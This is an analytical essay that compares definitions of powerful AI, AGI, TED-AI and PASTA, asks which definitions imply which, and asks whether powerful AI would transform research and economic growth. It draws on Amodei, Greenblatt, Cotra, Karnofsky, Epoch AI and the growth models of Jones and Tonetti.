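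Even read literally, the definition of powerful AI doesn't imply definitions that score mental abilities instead of work. An AI with no lasting memory might do a month's work by writing notes and rereading them at a hundred times human speed. It could qualify as powerful AI and still lose the ten points that Hendrycks and colleagues give for storing long-term memories.

Powerful AI does not strictly imply any definition of AGI that includes physical work. Amodei's AI has no body, and on the day it arrives, it can control only the robots that people have already built. If none of them can cut hair, barbers still outperform machines, and the surveys' high-level machine intelligence hasn't arrived. In his 2026 essay, Amodei points out that AI geniuses could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. That may well happen, but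 at some unknown time after powerful AI arrives.

Powerful AI comes a little closer to implying the surveys' other milestone, full automation of labor, because that milestone doesn't require the machines to have been built already. If powerful AI could quickly design a good robot barber, someone might reasonably argue that the milestone had been reached for barbering before any such robot existed. But Amodei's definition doesn't guarantee that the design would work, or that the robot would cost less than a human barber.

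For remote work, only a small extra assumption is needed to conclude that powerful AI would meet a limit on cost. With so many fast copies sharing the hardware, it would very probably cost less than human labor, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows up to five times the cost of human labor. However, that definition also requires the system to be on the market, so a model that its developer kept for internal use could be powerful AI without being AGI.

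### Top experts at human speed

The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI when it charts how its AGI forecasts have changed. TED-AI must match the top experts, and the project's test requires that it be able to automate 95 percent of American remote jobs. An AI that beats the most capable humans at everything they do through a computer clearly meets the first requirement, and it also meets the second.

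The test also requires the AI to be able to do any 10 percent of those jobs with at most half of the country's AI hardware. If there are 50 million remote jobs, 10 percent is 5 million, which half a million copies could do at ten times human speed. Amodei's definition requires that the hardware used to train the model be able to run millions of copies. Even if training used every AI chip in the country, half of those chips could run at least a million copies. So on the literal reading, powerful AI strictly implies TED-AI.

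TED-AI doesn't imply powerful AI, because it could run much slower and in far fewer copies. An AI that equals the top experts, works at human speed and needs half of the country's hardware to run 5 million copies would be TED-AI. But if its developer trained it on a twentieth of the country's hardware, the training hardware could run only 500,000 copies at human speed.

### What powerful AI must be able to automate

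Amodei's clauses are hard to test directly. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, worked out what an AI that satisfied them would have to be able to automate:

- AI research: AI could carry on AI research without people, at least about as fast as people would.
- Remote scientific work: in most relevant fields, AI could do nearly all the remote research of any one company or laboratory, once it had enough context.
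- Remote office work: AI could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt describes scientific work company by company because there might not be enough computing power to do all the work at once. A million AI copies running at ten times human speed could replace one drug company's 5,000 remote researchers 2,000 times over. But replacing all of the world's roughly 12 million researchers would take about 1.2 million copies, so even the full million would be too few, with none left for office work.

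On this reading, powerful AI doesn't quite guarantee TED-AI, because the "vast majority" of remote jobs might mean 90 percent, while TED-AI requires 95. Greenblatt places powerful AI halfway between the Superhuman AI Researcher and the more capable Superhuman Remote Worker, two milestones from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025.

The claim about AI research moves from brilliant individuals to a whole organisation. There is enough computing power for this, since a company with 5,000 technical staff could replace them with 5,000 copies at human speed, which is half a percent of a million. But Greenblatt mentions in a footnote that a company may need people who think differently from one another, and copies of one model may think too much alike. If every copy dismisses the same promising training method, none of the million will try it, whereas someone on a staff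 of 5,000 might have insisted on trying it. AI could then do any single job in the company but not run all its research.

Greenblatt sets this possibility aside because it would fit badly with the phrase "country of geniuses". That is a fair reading of Amodei, but the six clauses don't rule the possibility out. Powerful AI therefore implies automated AI research only if the copies are varied enough, or can notice when they are not. Greenblatt also allows people to settle an occasional trade-off between priorities, and doesn't require the AI to collect data from the physical world.

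He proposed these three abilities as a way to check Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, which he gave about a 6 percent chance of coming true. He would call the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously had none of the three by July 2027. AI research should be the easiest to judge, because AI companies will automate it as soon as they can. The test is generous, because an AI that could do AI research and nothing else would pass it without being powerful AI.

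### Research that still needs hands

Powerful AI may need technicians to carry out its experiments. If their work counts as part of the science that PASTA has to automate, powerful AI isn't PASTA until machines can do that work too.

In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Karnofsky considers AI that can propose experiments but not run them, and AI that can run them but can't get permission from regulators. He agrees that the last 1 percent of the work might hold up all the rest. His suggested test allows people to keep a few tasks, but only "quite a small and limited set", so that those tasks don't slow everything down.

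By that standard, lab work looks too large to ignore. If the head of a laboratory keeps five graduate students busy, an AI that plans ten times as fast could keep 50 busy, and a million copies could keep 50 million busy, about four times the number of researchers in the world. Not every copy would work on biology, and better planning would make some experiments unnecessary, but a shortage of people to do the lab work would still slow research a great deal. So powerful AI implies PASTA only if we decide that people who carry out an AI's instructions don't count against full automation, or if machines can do most of the lab work, though neither assumption is necessary in mathematics.

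Powerful AI could even depend on people to keep it running, because without good robots it could plan the necessary physical work but not do it. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes what self-sufficient AI would have to do if every human died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. The AI systems might make themselves smaller for a while to fit more copies onto the same hardware, but eventually they would need more chips. They would also have to find new materials as old ones ran out, and perhaps protect themselves from geomagnetic storms.

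Cotra and Lee also discuss a weaker milestone, in which people do only physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that AI can tell them what to do. Powerful AI comes close to this, because its definition includes giving directions to people. Cotra wonders whether a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, partly because the work is spread across so many places. If a machine can do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the other 1 percent. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people.

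Powerful AI might need people's knowledge as well as their physical labor, because it might not know what to tell them to do. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because particular workers know which settings keep particular machines from failing. An AI could be better than any Nobel laureate without knowing this, since the laureates don't know it. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on such knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that AI would work it out by trial and error. Either could happen, but an AI could meet Amodei's definition without it.

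A self-sufficient AI population wouldn't have to be powerful AI either. Humanity has sustained itself without anyone who could beat Nobel laureates in most fields. A large population of ordinary AI workers with good robots might do the same, at least until further growth required science that people have never done. Cotra expects that it eventually would.

### Whether a million average researchers equal a genius

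Many definitions of AGI require only the ability of a typical worker. A company could make millions of copies of such an AI and perhaps run them at ten times human speed. That would meet Amodei's requirement for copies and speed, but it would meet his requirement about Nobel laureates only if many average researchers could do what one genius does.

Many copies of an AI model that is only as good as an average mathematician could sometimes find a proof that one copy almost certainly would not. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a certain proof within a year. If *N* copies try independently and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is about 63 percent for a million copies. A computer can check the proofs, so nobody has to read the failed ones. But copies of one model tend to try the same things, so their attempts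 are not independent. If the proof depends on an idea that none of them would ever have, *p* is zero and adding more copies would not help.

Most research is also harder to check than a proof. When it depends on experiments and there isn't enough computing power or money to run them all, someone has to choose which to run. The AI Futures Project estimates that the experiments a top AI researcher chooses are worth about four times as much as those the median researcher chooses. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a year. If the median researcher's choices produce 100 units of progress, a top researcher's produce 400. Adding a million median researchers doesn't increase progress unless they choose better together than each would alone. With four times as much computing power, they could produce 400 units, but the top researcher could then produce 1,600.

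Greenblatt makes a similar point about real systems in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview. He thinks AI can already match people who are mediocre at machine-learning research, but that being mediocre is "not that helpful". He also thinks the field is shallow compared with mathematics, and that its improvements usually add up. If so, many average AI researchers might make a lot of progress by combining small improvements. Founding group theory, which he considers one of the greatest achievements in mathematics, probably takes a different kind of mind.

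Speed could help if the AI kept learning. An average researcher who thinks 100 times as fast gets a century of thought in a year, which is longer than almost anyone has to study a subject. But according to Greenblatt, today's AI soon stops improving when it learns a large body of code. In an hour it may understand the code as well as a person does after a few weeks, but it doesn't catch up with someone who has worked on the code for two years.

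Amodei allows several models working together to count as one system. If 1,000 copies of an AGI at the level of a typical worker could reliably do what one Nobel laureate does, perhaps each team of 1,000 would count as a genius. But millions of geniuses would then require billions of copies, and each team would have to coordinate its members and still work at ten times human speed. AGI at this level leads to powerful AI only if the work is easy to divide, good answers are easy to recognise and hardware is plentiful. These conditions may hold in parts of programming and mathematics, but Amodei's definition covers most relevant fields.

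A definition can set a higher human standard and still not imply powerful AI. Machines that did every task slightly better and more cheaply than people, but no faster, would qualify as high-level machine intelligence without meeting Amodei's requirement for speed.

### Whether automated AI research leads to powerful AI

Self-improvement replaces an AI with a better one rather than just making more copies of it. An AI that can do only AI research can't help a biologist, but it might build a successor that can. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own.

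Greenblatt argues on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that companies can train AI on small research tasks that a computer can score, such as getting a tiny model to a given level of performance as fast as possible. He expects this skill to carry over to real AI research. Once AI roughly matches the top human experts at that research, it can produce better AI researchers, which produce better ones still. His median guess is that four or five years of progress would then take one year. Most of the improvement would have to come from better algorithms, because hardware couldn't grow nearly as much in that time. He estimates that five years of overall progress would require about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress. He thinks AI would outperform people at any job, probably within a year after AI research is fully automated.

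However, automating AI research doesn't have to make it faster. AI that replaced a company's technical staff but worked no faster and chose no better experiments would pass Cotra's 25 percent test, but its successors would arrive at about the usual pace. An Automated Coder is even further from powerful AI, because faster coding speeds up only part of the research. Greenblatt estimated for Redwood Research that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70 percent faster. He thought powerful AI might come one to four years after AI fully automated engineering.

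The acceleration could also fade, since ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes a year, and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. If *b* is 0.7, five doublings take 2.8 years, and even an endless series would take 1/(1 − *b*) years, or about 3.3. If *b* is 1.2, each doubling takes longer than the last, and five take 7.4 years.

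In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated *b* at about 1.2 in its median case, counting only improvements in research taste. It was below 1 in 38 percent of simulations. Growth in computing power would also speed up progress, so *b* alone doesn't determine the outcome. After AI had fully automated AI research, some simulations reached superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalled until more computing power was available. The project's August 2026 update also simulates the training of each new model, which slows the acceleration somewhat.

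Even a rapid series of successors might excel only at AI research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. Patel's main doubt is about data. He thinks AI is so good at coding largely because companies paid experts to turn their judgment into training material. There is much less material on how to run a chip factory or persuade Congress to pass a bill, and a computer can't easily simulate a year of either.

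Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil is only 1.5 percent of it. Patel is right that a cheap input can be essential, but Greenblatt has a better argument, which is that AI trained in a huge variety of unfamiliar situations could learn how to learn on the job. It wouldn't have to know how to be an engineer at a particular factory before starting work there. Cotra similarly predicts in Planned Obsolescence that the AI systems at the end of this process will pick up new skills with orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Patel considers it an empirical question how far such learning would carry over, and there is no decisive evidence yet.

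Amodei's definition makes this last step a little easier, at least on the looser reading. Powerful AI wouldn't have to pass one of Patel's tests, which is whether AI could outmaneuver Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics. But it would have to be better than Nobel laureates at biology, where learning on the job may mean waiting for cells to grow. If Greenblatt is right, automated AI research would still come first and powerful AI perhaps a year later, so a forecast of one couldn't be used as a forecast of the other.

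### Why PASTA implies neither AGI nor powerful AI

In *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, Karnofsky sees a solid chance that PASTA will come before AI that can fully replace low-skilled workers. PASTA might not need to match people at certain kinds of movement and social interaction. For example, it could design a better artificial hip but be unable to help the patient out of bed. So PASTA doesn't imply AGI under any definition that covers all physical work.

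PASTA doesn't imply AGI limited to remote work, although a counterexample is harder to find here because research includes so much office work. PASTA can be a collection of specialised systems. Suppose thousands of them plan, run and interpret all the experiments in a company's automated laboratories. They never apply for grants, because the company pays for everything, and they never deal with customers. They would fail at selling insurance, teaching French or settling a dispute between colleagues. Science would no longer need people, but AI still couldn't do most remote jobs. PASTA's definition doesn't require a single general system, although companies might well find one easier to build than thousands of specialised ones.

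PASTA does not imply powerful AI either, since 10,000 AI scientists of ordinary ability and speed would count as PASTA. Karnofsky expects PASTA systems to copy themselves and run at different speeds, but neither is part of the definition. PASTA might improve itself until it became powerful AI, though this is subject to the same uncertainties as any other automated AI research.

Taken literally, PASTA implies automated AI research, because AI is a technology and PASTA covers all the human work needed to advance technology. But Karnofsky writes that PASTA could cause an explosion of progress "particularly if" it were as good as people at finding ways to make more PASTA, which suggests it might not be.

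### The verdicts

In this table, the literal reading of powerful AI is the one on which it exceeds the most capable humans at every remote task.

| From | To | Verdict | Further assumption | Counterexample without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Strict on the literal reading, otherwise conditional | Scientific ability brings ordinary office skills | AI that beats laureates but can't process an insurance claim |
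| Powerful AI | AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Conditional | It has all ten mental abilities, including lasting memory | AI that relies on rereading its notes |
| Powerful AI | High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Conditional | Good, cheap robots exist | AI that can't cut hair |
| Powerful AI | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Conditional | It is on sale at no more than five times human cost | A model that its developer keeps to itself |
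| Powerful AI | TED-AI | Strict on the literal reading, otherwise conditional | It can do 95 percent of remote jobs | AI that can do only 90 percent |
| Powerful AI | Automated AI research | Conditional | The copies think differently enough | A million copies with the same blind spot |
| Powerful AI | PASTA | Conditional | People who follow AI's instructions don't count, or machines do most lab work | AI that needs millions of technicians |
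| Powerful AI | Self-sufficient AI | None | Robots and know-how throughout the AI supply chain | AI that needs people to mine its quartz |
| Self-sufficient AI | Powerful AI | None | Each system beats laureates and works fast | Ordinary AI workers with good robots |
| TED-AI | Powerful AI | Conditional | Millions of copies, each somewhat above the top experts and ten times as fast as people | 500,000 copies at human speed |
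| AGI at the level of a typical worker | Powerful AI | Conditional | Work divides easily, good answers are cheap to recognise and hardware is plentiful | A million researchers who all lack the necessary idea |
| High-level machine intelligence | Powerful AI | Conditional | Millions of fast copies of a general system | Machines that are better and cheaper than people but no faster |
| Automated AI research | Powerful AI | Conditional, after a delay | Research accelerates for long enough, and the skills carry over to other fields | AI that replaces a company's researchers without speeding up their work |
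| PASTA | AGI | None | It can also do most work outside science | Specialised systems that can't sell insurance |
| PASTA | Powerful AI | None | It is better, faster and more numerous than human scientists | 10,000 AI scientists of ordinary ability |
| PASTA | Automated AI research | Strict if "all" includes AI research | It can improve AI as well as people can | AI that automates every other science |

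## Whether powerful AI would make AI transformative

The argument that powerful AI would be transformative has four premises:

1. Powerful AI multiplies the effort that goes into research.
2. More research effort makes discoveries come faster.
3. People build and adopt what AI discovers.
4. The economy or society then changes as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution.

If AI doubled the number of new drugs that reach patients each year, it would have sped up research and produced inventions that people use, but the effect would be much smaller than that of the Industrial Revolution. Whether AI is transformative therefore depends partly on how much of the initial increase remains after each step from research to inventions to their use.

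### From research effort to discoveries

A million fast copies would add at least ten million researchers' worth of thinking, but research also involves work by hand. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* goes through 14 tasks that an American occupational database lists for medical scientists. Epoch AI judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six of them, such as writing papers and applying for grants, but for only one of the five most important. Powerful AI could do more than those six because it can also operate any program and tell technicians what to do, but it would still need a technician or a robot to prepare a tissue sample.

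There is also some reason to doubt that more researchers would speed up progress much. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that economic models usually predict more growth from more researchers, but the world has already added a great many. Yet growth in the United States has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to economist Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future*.

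Amodei thinks talent matters more than numbers. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries come surprisingly late. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei believes that hundreds of such discoveries could be made if someone saw the connection.

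CRISPR is a good example of a missed connection, but we know about it only because it worked. Biology may contain thousands of equally promising clues that would turn out to be useless, and someone would have to test those too.

### Amodei's limits and the compressed century

Amodei does not expect intelligence alone to solve everything. He lists five things that limit what it can achieve:

- Speed of the outside world: cells, animals and hardware take their own time, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
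- Need for data: particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even vastly more computing power extends a prediction only a little.
- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments can hold back technology that works, as they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
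- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Most of these limits should loosen with time, and only the physical laws are absolute. AI might grow cell cultures that make some animal experiments unnecessary, or help physicists build a bigger particle accelerator sooner.

With these limits in mind, Amodei guesses that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal rate. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. Both would be at least 100 times the normal rate, but a single year would leave little time for repeated rounds of experiments, so almost everything would have to work the first time.

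Clinical trials are the most obvious reason to doubt this estimate. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that they are the hard part of developing a treatment, often requiring thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks drugs that work very well could realistically take about a year from start to finish.

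This argument is persuasive for infections, where a trial can show within months who fell ill, but less so for a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease 20 years later. Researchers would need an early sign that reliably predicts the disease, and confirming that it does could take years. Amodei accepts a version of this problem for aging. He thinks AI might double the human lifespan within the decade without anyone yet knowing that it had.

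Some readers find the pace Amodei predicts too cautious, as he expected. He answers in a footnote that this pace is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. But that is mainly a reason to want slower progress, and it doesn't show that AI couldn't go faster. He gives a better answer in another footnote, where he accepts that powerful AI will probably build even more powerful AI, but expects limits outside the AI, such as cells and hardware, to reduce the effect.

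### The bottleneck formula

How much these limits matter depends on how much of the work they affect. Suppose a project takes one year, and AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − *p* years, and the accelerated part takes *p*/*s*. The project now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* years, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole system runs when only part of it improves.

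| Share of work accelerated | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75 percent | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can accelerate only half of a project's work, the project would finish barely sooner with infinitely fast AI than with AI that works at 100 times human speed. To make the whole project ten times as fast, AI working at 100 times human speed would have to accelerate about 91 percent of the work, and AI working at ten times human speed would have to accelerate all of it.

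In many biology projects, thought takes up a much lower share of the time. The earlier example, a project with ten rounds of a week's thought and four weeks of growing cells, has a *p* of only 0.2. Even infinitely fast thought would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. If the formula covered every way AI could speed up research, Amodei's tenfold rate would be impossible in a field made up of such projects.

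But the formula assumes that AI does the same work as people, only faster. Amodei expects AI to choose better experiments and learn more from each one. If it needed two rounds of experiments instead of ten, the project would take about eight weeks instead of 50, or about a sixth of the time. The formula also covers only one project. A field could run 100 projects at once and make far more discoveries, even if each project took just as long. That would require more laboratories, though. If AI designed thousands of experiments for existing laboratories, the experiments would have to queue, and the slow part of each project could take longer than it does now.

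A laboratory can also move people and money to the work that AI can't do. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that spends a fixed budget as well as it can. Suppose AI does half of the work instantly and at almost no cost. The formula gives a speed-up of 2. But the laboratory can now afford twice as many people for the other half, and if they finish it twice as fast, the speed-up is 4. Extra staff can speed up work such as preparing samples, but they can't make cells grow faster.

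His model assumes that machines initially account for a third of the research budget and do half of the tasks. It also assumes that bottlenecks are as strong as in Amdahl's law, which is about what he and a co-author had estimated for the median field of science and technology. If AI then became infinitely good at a quarter of the tasks people now do, research would be at most four times as fast. If it became infinitely good at 90 percent of those tasks, research could be up to 225 times as fast.

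Benjamin Jones counts AI as transformative in a field if it makes progress there ten times as fast. AI can do that only if it takes over at least about half of what human researchers do, however intelligent it is. If it takes over 60 percent, machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but if it takes over 80 percent, they have to become only about ten times as productive. He concludes that powerful AI would not be transformative in any field where people still have to do more than half of the current human tasks outside a computer.

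As evidence for strong bottlenecks, he mentions that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that he could not invert by hand in a lifetime, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This shows that doing one task much faster may achieve little. It is weaker evidence about powerful AI, which would speed up nearly every task that can be done remotely, including deciding which matrix to invert.

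AI should speed up some fields much more than others. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing a drug or a chip requires physical processes, while AI can design, test and revise software thousands of times entirely on a computer. Amodei's tenfold rate might be too low for mathematics and too high for the study of aging.

### Weak links in the economy

Even if some fields advance 100 times as fast, the economy may not, because industries depend on each other. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow steps hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back the economy. Economists often call such tasks and industries weak links. Charles Jones observes that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors per person as in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive.

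Working with Christopher Tonetti, he has tried to measure how much weak links matter. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe the economy as a set of tasks that are all necessary. The strength of the weak links depends on a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *c* of all costs, and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of:

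(1 / (1 − *c*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of the economy. With their preferred elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, infinitely productive AI for all cognitive work would raise output by less than 20 percent. That would be a welcome gain, but it would happen only once and would not match the Industrial Revolution.

The result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.5, output would rise by 50 percent, and if it is 0.75, output would more than triple. The calculation also leaves out two of the main things people expect from powerful AI: that office workers who lose their tasks to AI will move to other work, and that AI will invent things that make the remaining work easier.

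Jones and Tonetti include invention in a second model, in which machines help produce ideas, ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If they improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result means that nothing in the model stops the acceleration in that case.

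These numbers are preliminary and depend partly on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines were already doing in each decade, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". Their lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than people is 3.6 percentage points a year, but it would be 0.1 if ChatGPT had overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two.

Their historical finding fits the bottleneck formula well, though, because taking over new tasks mattered more than getting better at existing ones. They estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth since then.

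Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. The two sides also disagree about when AI will remove those links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the weak-links model in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest case. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Charles Jones is willing to imagine. This forecast is consistent with the model, which can't be used to predict how soon robots will be able to rewire a house.

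### Research against broad automation

Formal research may also cause less growth than people think, which weakens the argument that faster discovery would lead to faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that American output per unit of labor grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or about a fifth. About half of the growth came from workers having more equipment and buildings. Much of the rest came from better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge.

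If powerful AI made research contribute ten times as much to growth and nothing else changed, research's contribution would rise from 0.4 percentage points to 4, and total growth would rise from 1.9 percent to 5.5 percent. That would be extraordinary, but far below the 20 to 30 percent in Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI. If research had caused all of the original 1.9 percent, the same tenfold increase would raise growth to 19 percent.

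The truth is probably somewhere in between. Epoch AI acknowledges that the data may understate the benefits of research, though it doubts that research causes most of the growth in productivity. The accounting also separates things that depend on each other. When a company buys a thousand computers, the purchase counts as equipment, not research, but the company could not have made it if nobody had invented the computer. Investment can bring growth without new inventions for a few years, because there are always old ones left to invest in, but over a century it would bring much less.

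Epoch AI accepts that using AI only to automate all research would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. But it expects AI to add more by replacing other labor, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on that labor as on research labor.

Amodei is less confident about economic growth than about medicine. In his "dream scenario", the developing world's economy grows by 20 percent a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Even then, the world economy could grow by 20 percent a year only if rich countries grew that fast too.

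But economic growth is a poor measure of a compressed century in medicine. If AI ended most cancer, heart disease and dementia within ten years, spending on hospitals might even fall. Most people would still consider the medical progress one of the greatest changes in history, and it would fit definitions of transformative AI that refer to human welfare. So powerful AI could be transformative through medicine alone, even if economists are right about growth.

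### Slow adoption

All of this assumes that people use what AI invents. Narayanan expects AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but thinks this will take decades. In AI as Normal Technology, he and Sayash Kapoor divide the process into better models, products built on them, early adoption, and finally adaptation, when organisations change how they work. Factory owners first tried replacing the steam engine with electricity and leaving everything else alone, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to work out how to rearrange factories around the assembly line and how to hire and train people for them.

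Narayanan thinks that adaptation to AI has not really started, even among software engineers, who took up AI early. AI speeds up writing and fixing code, but that was perhaps a third of their work before AI. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. By the bottleneck formula, even infinitely fast coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two-thirds may even be growing as code becomes easier to produce.

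The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the opposite objection with Amodei in February 2026. He thinks people blame slow adoption for failures of the AI itself. A new AI system can read all of a company's messages in minutes, and a company that has found a good one can run more copies of it. That should make AI easier to bring in than a new employee, and companies hire people all the time.

Amodei took a position between the two, expecting "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". Anthropic's yearly revenue had grown about tenfold two years in a row, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Large companies were adopting its coding tool, Claude Code, much faster than they usually adopt new technology. But they still needed approval from lawyers and security staff, and managers had to explain the tool to thousands of developers. He thought even a country of geniuses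 would have to go through similar steps.

His spending fits this view. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic invests more cautiously than its largest rivals because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. If he were certain that customers would pay for powerful AI as soon as it existed, he would have less reason for caution.

Anthropic's revenue shows that customers are buying AI quickly, but not that they have reorganised around it. A factory owner in 1900 could also buy an electric motor quickly without redesigning the factory. Adapting to powerful AI would probably take less time than adapting to electricity did, because the AI could itself draw up the new layout, rewrite the old software and train the staff. People would still have to approve the plan, and a hospital or a government might take years to do so.

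In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan disagree about whether this delay would protect the world from sudden change. Narayanan argues that AI has to learn many tasks inside real organisations, where mistakes are expensive, and that this limits the speed of AI progress itself. Cotra worries that AI companies will use their systems almost entirely to build better AI. The rest of the world would then notice little for a few years, until much more capable systems arrived all at once.

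She also points out that only the full replacement of human jobs has to wait for the most cautious adopters, while the first explosive effects could come from the least cautious, including criminals. Narayanan said that he would substantially change his mind if AI companies began to let their own systems manage teams, make purchases and move large amounts of money. This test is useful because it could give a result, either way, years before the effects show up in economic statistics.

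### AI that builds chips, robots and factories

Weak links no longer limit growth if machines can do every task. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that many growth models then give growth of 20 percent a year or more. Powerful AI couldn't do every task at first, but if it designed good robots, they could build factories that make chips and more robots.

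In the model by Jones and Tonetti, output in such an economy depends only on its machines and buildings, which economists call capital. Capital grows each year by:

(share of output invested × output per unit of capital) − share of capital that wears out

They assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. Each dollar of capital therefore produces 40 cents of output a year, and the annual growth rate is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent. An economy without workers would grow at about today's rate if the machines never improved and nobody invested more. If it invested half of its output, it would grow by 15 percent a year. If each machine also produced twice as much, it would grow by 35 percent a year.

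Continuous improvement has a similar effect. In the computer-industry version of the model, machines get about 10 percent more productive each year, which initially raises growth by 10 percentage points, to 13 percent. After about seven years, each machine produces twice as much, so capital grows by 11 percent a year and output by about 21 percent, which meets Cotra's test.

This is the strongest reply to the economists, because it uses their own model. But it assumes that the robots can do every essential task, including mining, construction and repairs, and that the economy doesn't run short of land, energy or permission to build. Most of Amodei's five limits would apply to a new chip factory as much as to a new drug. If σ were 0.3 and people were still needed for even 5 percent of tasks, infinite productivity at the rest would multiply output by about 3.6, and growth would eventually fall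 to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work.

Powerful AI would probably lead to transformative growth if it led to good robots, but Amodei's definition does not include them. They could easily take anywhere from a few years to a few decades to develop after powerful AI arrived.

### Transformation without powerful AI

This calculation requires only enormous numbers of robots that can do ordinary work cheaply. If AI of average ability could run warehouses, build houses and assemble more robots, the calculation would hold even if no AI could outdo a Nobel laureate. The Industrial Revolution likewise relied on machines with no intelligence.

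Epoch AI expects several disruptive waves of automation before AI takes over research, because research jobs require a wide range of skills, including planning long projects, working with other people and handling equipment. By the time AI has all of these skills, it will probably be able to do many more routine jobs too. Epoch AI thinks that even after AI takes over research, most economic growth will come from ordinary work.

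Falling prices make this more plausible. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, a task that cost $169 to do with AI would cost $13 a year later and $1 the year after that. AI of ordinary ability might be too expensive for most employers at first, but not for long.

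Without robots, however, ordinary AI would probably not be transformative. Jones and Tonetti assume infinitely productive AI for all cognitive work, and they still find a gain of less than 20 percent if weak links constrain the economy as much as they think. Call centers and accounting firms might have almost no staff, a huge upheaval for their former workers, while the economy as a whole grew only a little faster.

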